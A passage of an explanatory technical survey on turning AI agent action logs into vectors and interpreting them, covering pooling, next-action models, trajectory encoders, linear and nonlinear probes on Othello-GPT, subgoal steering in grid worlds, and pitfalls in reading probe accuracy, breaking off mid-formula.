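# Interpreting learned representations of AI agent action logs

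## How an action log becomes a vector

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking actions and responding to what comes back. It may play a board game, move across a simulated grid or run commands on a computer. Most commercial agents today combine a large language model with a *harness*, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and history. The agent's software records the sequence of its actions, usually with the observations that came back, in an *action log*. The log of one complete run on one task is a *trajectory*, and one action and the observation that follows it make up a *step*.

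There are far too many of these logs to read. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), which proposes a database of agent logs, reports that agents' consumption of text grew about fourteenfold between February and August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many language models. *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, starts from the complaint that people look at such records mostly for outcomes. Benchmarks show whether an agent succeeded, but not what it did or how.

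One way to handle a large volume of logs is to turn each log, or each step, into a vector, which is a list of three to a few thousand numbers. Software can then compare, sort and search the vectors by arithmetic. The model that reads the logs and produces the vectors is the *observer model*. The vectors come with no explanation of what their numbers mean, so interpreting them means finding out which properties of the agent's behaviour they encode. Those properties depend largely on how the vectors were produced.

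### What a log holds

The simplest logs come from board games. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip each other's. Each transcript lists only the tiles played, with no picture of the board and no record of which discs flipped. The four central tiles hold discs from the start, and each of the other sixty is one word in the model's vocabulary. For example, A4 is word 4 and H6 is word 58. Each move is therefore one token, the unit that a language model reads.

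The logs in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) include observations as well as actions. They come from a seven-by-seven grid world with eight coloured cells and four walls, where an agent moves in four directions and has to step on certain colours in a set order. Before each move, the log records the whole grid as 637 zeros and ones, 13 for each of the 49 cells, which mark whether the cell holds each of the eight colours, each of the four walls, or the agent. The log omits the reward and the task, so it has no record of which colours the agent was trying to reach.

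A step in a coding agent's log is mostly text. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* is a common file format for the logs of agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands. In one of its examples, a user asks for a file called hello.txt. The agent's step contains a message to the user, a line of reasoning, a call to the file_write tool with the path and content as arguments, the observation that the file now exists, and the step's token counts and cost (520 tokens in, 80 out, $0.00045).

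In real logs, as Zheng and Yang describe them, one user request can set off many steps, a session contains many requests, and the session branches whenever the agent starts subagents. Each call to the language model also repeats much of the earlier conversation, so the raw record contains many copies of the same text. When an agent runs for a long time, the harness *compacts* its context by replacing old messages with a summary. After that, the full history in the log differs from what the model received.

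Someone has to decide which parts of a log to keep and where to divide it. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) converts datasets from many agents into one alternating sequence of actions and observations. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) also keeps the agent's written thoughts, so each step has a thought, an action and a result. *AgentSim* (2026) stores runs in two forms, one with the complete prompts and reasoning and one with only the sequence of tool calls and their inputs and outputs. It recommends the second form for training models that predict actions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) keeps the least, mapping each message to one of 6 to 42 symbols, depending on the dataset. The symbol is normally the name of the function called, so an edit to a parser and an edit to a help page look identical.

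Some of these choices matter little. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tried to predict from logs whether a run would succeed. In one benchmark, they sometimes counted each tool call as a step and sometimes grouped calls that the agent made together into one step. On the tasks where they compared the two methods, the results agreed to within 0.01 AUROC (the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing). Other choices can invalidate the results. In a simulated clinic, the agent states its diagnosis in the last step, and the benchmark grades that diagnosis, so they removed the last step from every log.

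### Counting actions

The simplest vector needs no learning at all. Take a coding agent with only three actions, and count how often each one occurs.

| Log | Read | Edit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read, read, edit, test | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B: edit, test, edit, test | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C: edit, test, read, read | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The distance between A and B is √((2−0)² + (1−2)² + (1−2)²) = √6, or about 2.45. That seems reasonable, since agent A read the code before editing and agent B went straight to editing. But the distance between A and C is zero, even though C also edited first and only read the code afterwards.

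Dividing the counts by the length of the log gives the simplest case of *mean pooling*, the commonest way to squeeze many vectors into one:

v = (1/T) Σₜ eₜ

Here T is the number of steps, eₜ is the vector of step t, Σₜ is the sum over steps 1 to T, and v is the pooled vector. With read as (1, 0, 0), edit as (0, 1, 0) and test as (0, 0, 1), logs A and C both become (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), because a sum is the same in any order. Even very detailed step vectors would not make v depend on the order of the steps, as long as each eₜ depends only on its own step.

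Counting pairs of neighbouring actions would separate A from C, because only A contains a read followed by an edit, and only C contains a test followed by a read. But 42 symbols give 1,764 possible pairs, and each action added to the pattern multiplies the number of possibilities by 42.

Cho and colleagues studied how much information order carries in real logs by measuring how hard it is to guess an agent's next activity. Knowing only how frequent each activity is overall leaves an average uncertainty of 2.44 bits across five datasets, about the same as choosing among five or six equally likely options. Knowing the previous activity reduces this to 0.93 bits, or roughly two options. They also built a map for each dataset of which activities can follow which. On eight datasets, these maps rejected at least 99.9% of real logs whose steps had been shuffled.

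To get richer vectors than counts, researchers take the internal state of a model trained to predict the next action, train an encoder on whole trajectories, or apply a general text model to each step. Only the first two methods learn their vectors from the logs.

### Predicting the next action

A next-action model reads a log from left to right and, at each step, assigns a probability to every action that might come next. Training adjusts its weights to make this loss small:

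L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ)

In this formula, aₜ is the action the agent took at step t, hₜ is the history before it (earlier actions and any observations the log has), and p(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the model gave to aₜ. If the model gave the true action a probability of 0.9, the step adds 0.11 to the loss; at 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6.

An action is one token in Othello but may be several hundred in a coding agent's log, where log p(aₜ | hₜ) is a sum over those tokens. One long edit can therefore outweigh dozens of short commands. Zheng and Yang explain that developers who fine-tune language models on agent logs usually feed in the full conversation but compute the loss only on the tokens that the agent produced, so the observations serve as context. Kobayashi and colleagues instead added a second loss term for predicting the next observation, weighted by λ, and found that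 a small λ improved the representations.

The vector is a by-product of predicting the next move. Othello-GPT has eight layers, each of which computes a *hidden state* of 512 numbers for every move so far, using only that move and earlier ones. A final classifier turns the last layer's hidden state for the latest move into sixty scores, one per tile. Since the classifier has no other input, the history can affect the prediction only through those 512 numbers.

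After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised transcripts can't account for this accuracy, because when Li and colleagues retrained the model without any game that opened on C5, a quarter of the possible games, its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%. To find out what the hidden states contain, researchers use *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a known property off the vectors.

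However, the loss preserves only information that helps predict actions. If every agent in a collection runs the tests after an edit, whatever its goal, a model can predict that step perfectly even if its hidden state contains no information about the goal.

### Encoding a whole trajectory

A hidden state corresponds to one moment in a run. To get a *trajectory embedding*, a single vector that represents the whole run, researchers can train an encoder that takes the complete log as input. The training objective determines which runs get similar vectors.

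*On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses reconstruction on logs of simulated walking and hopping robots. Its encoder splits a trajectory into stretches of similar movement, called skills, then runs the sequence of skills through a small transformer (the kind of network inside language models) and compresses the result into ten numbers. A decoder receives those ten numbers and the robot's current state, and has to reproduce the action taken. Because the current state already explains much of the action, the ten numbers need to add only what stays the same throughout the run, such as how well this particular robot walks. Another loss term keeps the vectors close to a standard bell-shaped distribution.

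They also tried averaging the skill vectors directly. For the Walker2D robot, the logs came from controllers at three levels of ability, with average scores of 3,064, 4,360 and 5,912. The team then trained new controllers to imitate each level. Using the averaged vectors, the new controllers scored 1,058, 776 and 797, so scores no longer rose with the level imitated. Using the full encoder, they scored 2,046, 3,783 and 5,053. Pooling alone may not explain the difference, because the full encoder also ends in mean pooling. But it pools after the transformer has combined information across steps, and it has its own training, which the plain average lacks.

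Contrast is another objective. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran each trajectory through the encoder twice, with different random parts of the network switched off, which gives two slightly different vectors z and z′. The core of their loss is

ℓ = −log [ exp(s(z, z′)/ρ) / Σₖ exp(s(z, zₖ)/ρ) ]

where s is cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way), zₖ runs over the other vectors in the batch, z′ among them, and ρ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count. The loss is small when z lies near its twin and far from everything else. Further terms pull segments of a trajectory towards the whole. Instead of pooling, the encoder places an extra token at the front of the sequence, whose final vector serves as the summary, and it marks every step with its time, so that order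 can survive.

This objective pushes apart any two different runs, even two by the same controller using the same strategy. Such runs still end up near each other because of how the encoder generalises, and researchers have to check each time that they do.

The third common objective is to place the vectors of successful runs apart from those of failed runs. The clearest recent example works on top of a text model.

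### Borrowing a text model

Learning to represent steps made of long text from scratch takes a lot of resources. General text-embedding models have already learned from other text to place passages with similar content near each other. Gill and colleagues used one such model, text-embedding-3-large, without changing its weights, to turn each action and each observation separately into a vector of 3,072 numbers. Their logs came from three language models working as agents on customer-service tasks, function calling and the simulated clinic.

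First they pooled each run into one vector and fitted a small classifier for each task on about 33 runs with known outcomes. The classifiers ranked the remaining runs with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.93, depending on the benchmark and agent. This result is due to the text model alone, because no training on agent logs went into the vectors.

They then added a small encoder, Precog-RM, which reduces each step to 128 numbers, runs the steps through a two-layer transformer and averages the output. They did train this encoder on logs, using each run's outcome. For each task, the reference points are the average vector of a few successful runs and that of a few failed ones, and training moves the vector of each new run towards the point that matches its outcome. The encoder matched or beat the best task-specific classifier in eight of nine combinations of benchmark and agent. On benchmarks absent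 from its training, it did no better than an untrained encoder, so the arrangement it had learned did not carry over to new domains.

Precog-RM ignores order by design, and its results seem at odds with those of Cho and colleagues. Giving the encoder the position of each step lowered AUROC on new tasks from 0.906 to 0.814, and shuffling the steps afterwards barely changed that (0.811). Removing the transformer, so that each step went into the average independently of the others, lowered AUROC by about as much (to 0.803). These figures come from single training runs, but success in these tasks probably depends much more on which steps occur together in a run than on their order. The exception was GPT-5-mini's function-calling runs, where a classifier that counted pairs of neighbouring states reached 0.948, against 0.913 for one that counted single states and 0.873 for Precog-RM. Pooling can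 therefore discard most of the information that predicts the next action without harming predictions of success.

### The observer's vectors and the agent's own

All of these vectors belong to the observer model and are not direct measurements of the agent. Most of the games in the Othello experiment consist of random legal moves, so those games had no player whose plans the hidden states could reflect. In the grid world, the logged moves came from dynamic programming, which calculates shortest paths exactly and has no hidden states of its own. If the observer's vectors contain information about where such an agent is heading, the observer has inferred it from the moves.

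To learn what an agent computed while it was choosing an action, a researcher has to record the agent's own activations, which requires access to its weights. An observer's vectors instead show what can be predicted from the logs as a whole. These can differ because an observer trained on outcomes carries information about how similar runs ended, which the agent may never have had, and because the agent may have relied on reasoning that the log leaves out. Only one of the three agents that Gill and colleagues studied exposed its reasoning. For that agent, on the customer-service tasks, adding the reasoning text to the pooled vectors left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.906 with it, 0.910 without). This suggests that omitting the reasoning does little harm when the aim is to predict success, but it is weak evidence about anything else.

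The network that encodes an action log can also be the agent that produces it. Kobayashi and colleagues later let their next-action model choose moves itself, so its hidden states in those runs are the agent's own.

### Why the coordinates mean nothing yet

The first coordinate in the table of counts means "number of reads" because a person defined it that way, but nobody defines the coordinates of a learned vector, and the training objective often doesn't determine them. For example, suppose a model computes its scores as Wv, where v is the hidden state and W is a weight matrix. If we rotate every hidden state by R and replace W with WR⁻¹, the scores don't change, because WR⁻¹Rv = Wv, so the loss doesn't change either.

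Rotating the edit and test axes of the count vectors by 45 degrees changes A to (2, 1.41, 0) and B to (0, 2.83, 0). They are still 2.45 apart, but the second coordinate now mixes edits with tests, and the third is the difference between them. Training could produce either version, or any of infinitely many others, depending on the model's random starting weights.

Further training can also shift the vectors. When Mone and colleagues continued training their encoder on new behaviour, they added a penalty to keep the vectors of old trajectories near their previous positions. They still had to recompute the *clusters*, the groups of neighbouring vectors, from scratch.

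Rotating the vectors doesn't change the distances between them, but a distance alone doesn't show why two logs are close. They may share a task, a tool, a writing style or an outcome. Determining which requires evidence from outside the model, such as a test result, a known board position or a person's description of the run.

Some objectives do favour particular axes, but researchers still have to work out what each axis represents by other means. Ge and colleagues raised and lowered single coordinates of their ten-dimensional embeddings, let a controller act on the altered vectors, and watched how the simulated walker moved. It leaned forward as it walked when they lowered one of the coordinates and fell over backwards when they raised it.

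## Probing models that predict the next action

Researchers can test whether a hidden state contains a fact if they know that fact from another source. In Othello, a short program can replay the moves to determine what is on each tile. If a probe can predict a tile's contents from the hidden state alone, in games it wasn't trained on, the hidden state carries information about the board.

### How a probe works

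A *linear probe* multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned weights:

p(x) = softmax(Wx)

Here x is the hidden state and W has one row for each possible answer. For one Othello tile, W has three rows (black, white and empty) of 512 weights each. Multiplying a row by x gives a score for that answer, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. Each row is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further x lies along the "black" direction, the more probable black becomes. A board of 64 tiles needs 64 × 3 = 192 directions.

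A *nonlinear probe* has an extra layer:

p(x) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations, such as two conditions holding at once. A nonlinear probe can therefore find properties that a linear one misses. However, the property no longer corresponds to a single direction, and a powerful probe may compute the property itself instead of detecting it in the model's representations.

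The procedure is much the same for any observer model:

1. Train the observer model on the logs and freeze its weights, so that training the probe can't add the property to it.
2. Run the model over many logs and save the hidden state at each step, together with the known value of the property.
3. Train the probe on some of the runs.
4. Measure its error on the other runs. Neighbouring steps of one run often have similar hidden states and the same value of the property, so dividing the data by step can put near-copies on both sides.
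5. Repeat everything with an untrained copy of the network, whose weights are random.

Probing an untrained copy of the model is necessary because even random weights preserve some information about the input, which a probe can recover. Only the improvement over the untrained copy is due to what the model learned from the logs.

### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues applied this procedure to Othello-GPT, the eight-layer model they had trained only on lists of moves. Whether a tile is occupied depends only on whether its name has appeared in the list. A disc's colour is harder to work out, because each move flips every line of opposing discs it encloses, and one disc can flip many times in a game.

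Li and colleagues' linear probes did poorly. At the best layer they got 20.4% of tiles wrong, compared with 26.7% at the best layer of an untrained network. (Always answering "empty" is wrong about half the time.) The nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer, while their error on the untrained network never fell below 25.4%. The probe's extra layer therefore helped much only when the network had been trained. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

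They also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games, in which people were playing to win. This version had far fewer games to learn from, and its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time. Nonlinear probes still recovered the board from its activations, with an error of 9.4% in the best layer.

### Editing the board

A probe can be accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds. To test whether the model uses it, Li and colleagues made *interventions*, editing the hidden state to correspond to a slightly different board, and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. Suppose the disc on E6 is white. If the model uses its board representation, changing E6 to black in the hidden state should make it predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc there, even though the input list of moves hasn't changed.

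To make the edit, they ran the probe's training in reverse. Training normally adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the hidden state alone. For the edit, they kept the weights fixed and adjusted the hidden state:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

B′ is the board they wanted, L is the probe's error measured against B′, and α is the size of each adjustment. They repeated the adjustment until the probe predicted B′. Editing one layer was not enough, because the next layer could restore the original disc from information the edit had not changed. They therefore edited the hidden state of the latest move at the fourth layer, let the model compute the next layer, edited that layer too, and continued through the last layer.

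They compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06 in a further 1,000 cases where no sequence of legal moves can produce the edited board, so memorised games can't explain that result.

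Interventions can also show which parts of the board a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues flipped the tiles one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the model's top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the tiles that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too, as expected if it had learned to predict strategic choices.

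### Mine or yours

The linear probes did poorly because of their labels. Two papers from 2023 replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe recovers nearly the whole board. The papers are *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, and *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, by Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu.

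| Probe error (%) in layer | Black/white, linear, untrained network (Li and colleagues) | Black/white, linear (Li and colleagues) | Black/white, nonlinear (Li and colleagues) | Mine/yours, linear (Hazineh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
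| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

The last column comes from a separately trained model of the same size, on which linear probes for black and white had an error of about 25%. Nanda and colleagues used the original Othello-GPT and reached 99.6% accuracy on 1,000 whole held-out games.

A linear probe can fail to recover whether a disc is black or white even when the hidden state linearly encodes whether it is mine or yours. Let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then the product m × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the hidden state encodes m and t as two separate directions, a linear probe for black can only compute a sum of the form am + bt + d. This sum must be positive when the disc is black, which happens when (m, t)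 is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and negative when it is white, which happens when (m, t) is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Adding the sums for the two black cases gives 2d, so d must be positive. Adding the sums for the two white cases also gives 2d, so d must be negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, but a nonlinear probe can compute the product.

The relative labels also fit the task better, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of "my" discs and "yours". A model that uses relative labels therefore needs to learn the rule only once. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier moves) that draw only on every other move, and so on only one player's moves.

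*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) later compared these probes with a stricter baseline than an untrained network. A classifier given only a record of which player had placed each disc, without the flips, got 80% of tiles right. The linear black/white probe got 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear mine/yours probe got 99%.

A failed probe may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong label. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, since black and white are the obvious categories for a person looking at a board. The same could easily happen with a coding agent's log, where a probe for the line number of the agent's next edit might fail while a probe for the distance from its last edit succeeds. When a linear probe fails but a nonlinear one succeeds, it makes sense to look for a different description of the property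 before concluding that the representation is complicated.

The new labels also made interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated adjustments with one addition at each layer, x′ = x + αw, where w is the probe's direction for the desired answer. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the older method did. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

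They also found a direction for whether the latest move had flipped a given tile. Subtracting it from the hidden state reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model uses this information too, although less cleanly.

The model's internal board doesn't explain all of its predictions. From about move 30 onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Most of the few empty tiles left by then are legal moves, so the model may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. But editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected (errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11), so the model probably uses both mechanisms together.

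### From tiles to rules

Researchers have since used Othello-GPT to study how such facts fit together. A set of 192 separate directions doesn't show, for example, that "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" have anything in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe from two sets of vectors, one vector r for each square and one vector f for each possible content. Its score for a square s having content c is

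score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

where B is a matrix that the probe computes from the hidden state. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 weights instead of the linear probes' 98,304. The original linear directions could be recalculated from it almost exactly, which suggests that they are combinations of a "where" part and a "what" part. Interventions with the new probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Lee and colleagues searched for the best edit strengths separately for each test position, though, so the errors would probably be higher with a fixed strength.

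Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for where the model computes legal moves from the board. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree, which uses a series of yes/no questions about the board to predict how active the neuron is. In the sixth layer, 913 of 2,048 neurons followed such rules closely. A typical rule describes one diagonal pattern that makes a particular move legal.

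They then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal. It fell that far in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect is specific to the pattern but incomplete, so other parts of the model must contribute to the same predictions.

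Real collections of logs mix tasks with different rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on two games at a time to find out whether each game gets its own representation. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line, so the same list of moves can lead to a different board than in standard Othello. They trained a board probe for each game, then used one game's probe to edit the model's representation of the board in the other. This worked nearly as well as using the matching probe, so the model represents both boards in largely the same way.

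Another variant, Iago, keeps the rules of Othello but scrambles the names of the tiles. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 when compared directly and 0.98 after the best-fitting rotation. Shuffled directions fitted the same way reached only 0.68. The Othello and Iago directions therefore have nearly the same structure but are rotated relative to each other.

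Hidden states can also help find unusual steps in a log. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) gave Othello-GPT games that contained illegal moves. Linear probes separated legal from illegal moves and distinguished three ways of breaking the rules: playing on an occupied tile, enclosing no opposing disc, and making a move that only the other player could make.

They also tried to detect illegal moves without labelled examples, by measuring how far the hidden state travels at each move:

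dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

Here zₜ is the hidden state after the fifth layer at move t. They compared each distance with the usual distance at that point in legal games. A move scores high if the hidden state travels less over the four moves starting with that one than over the four before it, so the score can flag a move only after a few more have been played. It separated illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of 0.68. Measuring the distances in the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few learned features, raised this to 0.75, but that was the best result from eight types of autoencoder. Such a score could help choose which moves to inspect first, but it would raise many false alarms.

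### Reading an agent's subgoal

The moves determine the board by fixed rules, but an agent's goal is harder to infer because several goals can explain the same opening moves. Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether a next-action model learns to represent goals that are never stated in its training logs.

In their grid world, each task is a chain of subgoals, and each subgoal is a fixed pair of colours that the agent has to visit in order. Eight colours make four subgoals, and each of the 16 training tasks chains three of them. The agent therefore switches subgoals during a task, and the log doesn't mark the switch. They also built an environment around a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", which moves by applying force to eight joints and whose subgoals are single colours. The grid-world model was a transformer. The ant model was a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary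 of the history instead of looking back over it at every step.

Linear probes, one trained on each layer of the frozen six-layer grid-world transformer, predicted the current subgoal from the hidden state at that moment. In the early layers, the probes were right about 30% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four subgoals. Around the middle of the network, accuracy jumped to about 50%.

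This accuracy is far below that of the Othello probes, but some of the uncertainty comes from the logs. An agent that has just turned left could be heading for any colour on that side of the grid. The probes put more and more probability on the correct subgoal as the agent kept moving. A model that tracks the evidence well should be uncertain at first, so an average over all steps understates how well it identifies the subgoal later.

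Probe accuracy generally stayed high from the middle of the network to its end. In models trained for more than 100,000 steps, however, it fell near the output, possibly because the last layers only have to produce the next move and no longer have to distinguish subgoals that call for the same one, such as a step to the left.

These probes read an observer's estimate of where another agent is heading. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, instead probed the agent itself, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, as it navigated grids written out as text. Nonlinear probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the agent and its goal. The model's hidden states contained more information about the layout and about several moves ahead before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next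 move afterwards. The result of probing an agent directly can therefore depend on when within a step researchers probe it.

### Steering towards a subgoal

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether they could make the model pursue a chosen subgoal. For each subgoal they trained a *controller*, a matrix U that changes the hidden state e at one layer:

e′ = e + Ue

The Othello interventions add a fixed vector, which changes every hidden state in the same way. Here the change depends on the hidden state, so the same controller can lead to a step left in one position and a step up in another. The team froze the model's weights and trained each controller on stretches of log in which the agent was pursuing the matching subgoal, adjusting U to make the agent's actual moves more probable.

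In the test, the model chose its own moves in tasks longer than any in training, with six subgoals in the grid world and four in the ant's world instead of three. None of the transitions between subgoals in these tasks had appeared in training. The team switched on the controllers in the right order, changing to the next one whenever the model completed a subgoal. With the controllers near the middle of the network, the model completed the whole chain in a large share of trials in both worlds. The model had therefore learned each subgoal as a separate behaviour that could be combined with others in new orders, although it was trained only to predict single actions and observations.

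The controllers still worked about as well when the team replaced some of the moves in the grid-world training logs with random ones, so good logs were not essential.

### Finding the switches without labels

The probes and controllers both needed someone to label the subgoals, and real logs rarely have such labels. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore built a *metacontroller*, a second network that has to discover the subgoals and the moments when they change. It reads the frozen model's hidden states and produces a short code of eight numbers, and it turns this code into a controller. At each step it proposes a new code z̃ₜ and combines it with the previous one:

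zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

βₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that works as a gate. When it is 0, the old code stays in force. When it is 1, the new code replaces it.

Training rewards the metacontroller for making the agent's actual moves more probable. During training it can look at the whole run, including the future, so it could simply pass the answers to the model one move at a time. To prevent this, the loss has a second term:

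L = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | o₁:ₜ, z₁:ₜ) + α Σₜ KLₜ

Here o₁:ₜ are the observations so far and z₁:ₜ the codes so far. KLₜ measures how far the proposed code's distribution is from a standard bell-shaped one, and α sets the weight of this penalty. A code that carries specific information about the future increases the penalty, while a proposal that the gate ignores can match the standard distribution and add no penalty. For suitable values of α, the best solution is to send one informative code at the beginning of each subgoal and keep it until the next subgoal begins.

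The metacontroller learned to keep its gate near 0 for long stretches and raise it to nearly 1 when the agent changed subgoals, although the loss did not require the gate to be all or nothing. In both environments, these jumps matched the true subgoal changes almost perfectly, even though the subgoals were withheld during training.

Finding the switches between subgoals depended on freezing the next-action model first. When the metacontroller and the next-action model were trained together, for most values of α the gate opened once at the start of the run and never again. Next-action training alone had apparently organised the hidden states around subgoals, and the metacontroller needed this structure to find the switches.

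The evidence about what the codes mean is weaker. In the ant's world, the team collected codes that were active when the ant reached a given colour, then inserted them into new runs on different layouts. Inserting a "go to blue" code at step 30 raised the share of runs that reached blue from 23% to 36%. Another test used pairs of colours that never follow each other in the training logs. When the team tried to send the ant from the first colour to the second, the success rate rose from 10% to 24%. The codes clearly make the ant more likely to reach a colour, but most runs still failed. The team took the codes from random samples, which probably made them less precise.

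The codes still sped up learning. Kobayashi and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to train a new policy that chose codes instead of single moves, and it learned the long test tasks. The pretrained model, choosing single moves, had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of completing such a task by luck, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from.

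### Why reading and steering work best at different depths

Kobayashi and colleagues could read subgoals from the middle of the network almost to its end, but steering worked best in the middle. Much of this difference comes from the structure of these networks. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, the *residual stream*, that passes through the whole network. Information added by one layer stays readable until later layers overwrite it. But an edit affects only later layers, so if the layers that use the information come before the edit, changing it has no effect on the prediction.

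The Othello experiments fit this account. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and found that the edits worked mainly in the middle layers. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, even though probes performed near their best there. By then the model has mostly finished turning the board into moves, since the neurons that Singh and colleagues identified as doing this are concentrated in the sixth and seventh layers. Editing too early fails because, as Li and colleagues found, the first layers haven't yet built a reliable representation of the board, so there is little to edit, and later layers can write the original board back.

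A model can even encode information in its last layer, where no later layer can use it. Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-layer version of Othello-GPT, and a linear probe recovered the board state from it about as well as from the first layer of the large model. Editing the model's representation of the board didn't change its predictions as expected. The smallest version still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, so it must have relied on something simpler.

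The best layer for steering also depends on the task. In the model that Chawla and colleagues trained on Othello and NoMidFlip, a probe could identify the game with about 90% accuracy from the fifth layer onwards, but steering the model towards NoMidFlip worked only at the fifth layer. They repeated the experiment with DelFlank, a game so unlike Othello that a few moves are usually enough to tell them apart. There, steering worked at the second and third layers and had almost no effect at the fifth, because earlier layers had already determined which rules the model would use. Researchers therefore have to find the best layers for probing and steering separately for each model and property, using held-out accuracy for probing and changes in the predicted actions for steering.

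## What a successful probe does and does not establish

When a probe predicts a property from a model's vectors, it is tempting to conclude much more than that. The usual reasoning goes like this:

1. A probe can predict the property from the vectors, so the property is decodable.
2. The model must therefore have learned to encode it.
3. If the model encodes the property, it uses it to make its predictions.
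4. The probe will therefore also read the property correctly on new tasks and new agents.

Othello-GPT supports the first three steps unusually well, because the rules of the game determine the right answer for every tile and every edit. Logs from working agents rarely allow such clear-cut tests, and each step can fail even when the one before it holds.

### Is the property decodable?

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common each outcome is. Suppose 880 of 1,000 coding runs fail, and a probe predicts the outcome correctly for 900 of them, or 90%. A program that always predicts failure would be correct for 88% without using the representations at all. If the probe's 900 correct predictions consist of 860 failures and 40 successes, it has missed 80 of the 120 successful runs. Averaging its accuracy on failures (98%) and on successes (33%) gives about 66%, compared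 with 50% for guessing.

Real logs can be nearly this lopsided. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analysed 80,036 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, 83.3% of which had failed.

A probe can't raise its AUROC by always giving the more common answer, but AUROC can still mislead when the runs come from many tasks. In an example from the same paper, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that labels every run of the first task a success and every run of the second a failure is right for 18 of the 20 runs and has an AUROC of 0.90, although it uses only the task's identity. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5.

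The pooled score is a weighted average of two others:

A(pooled) = w · A(within) + (1 − w) · A(between)

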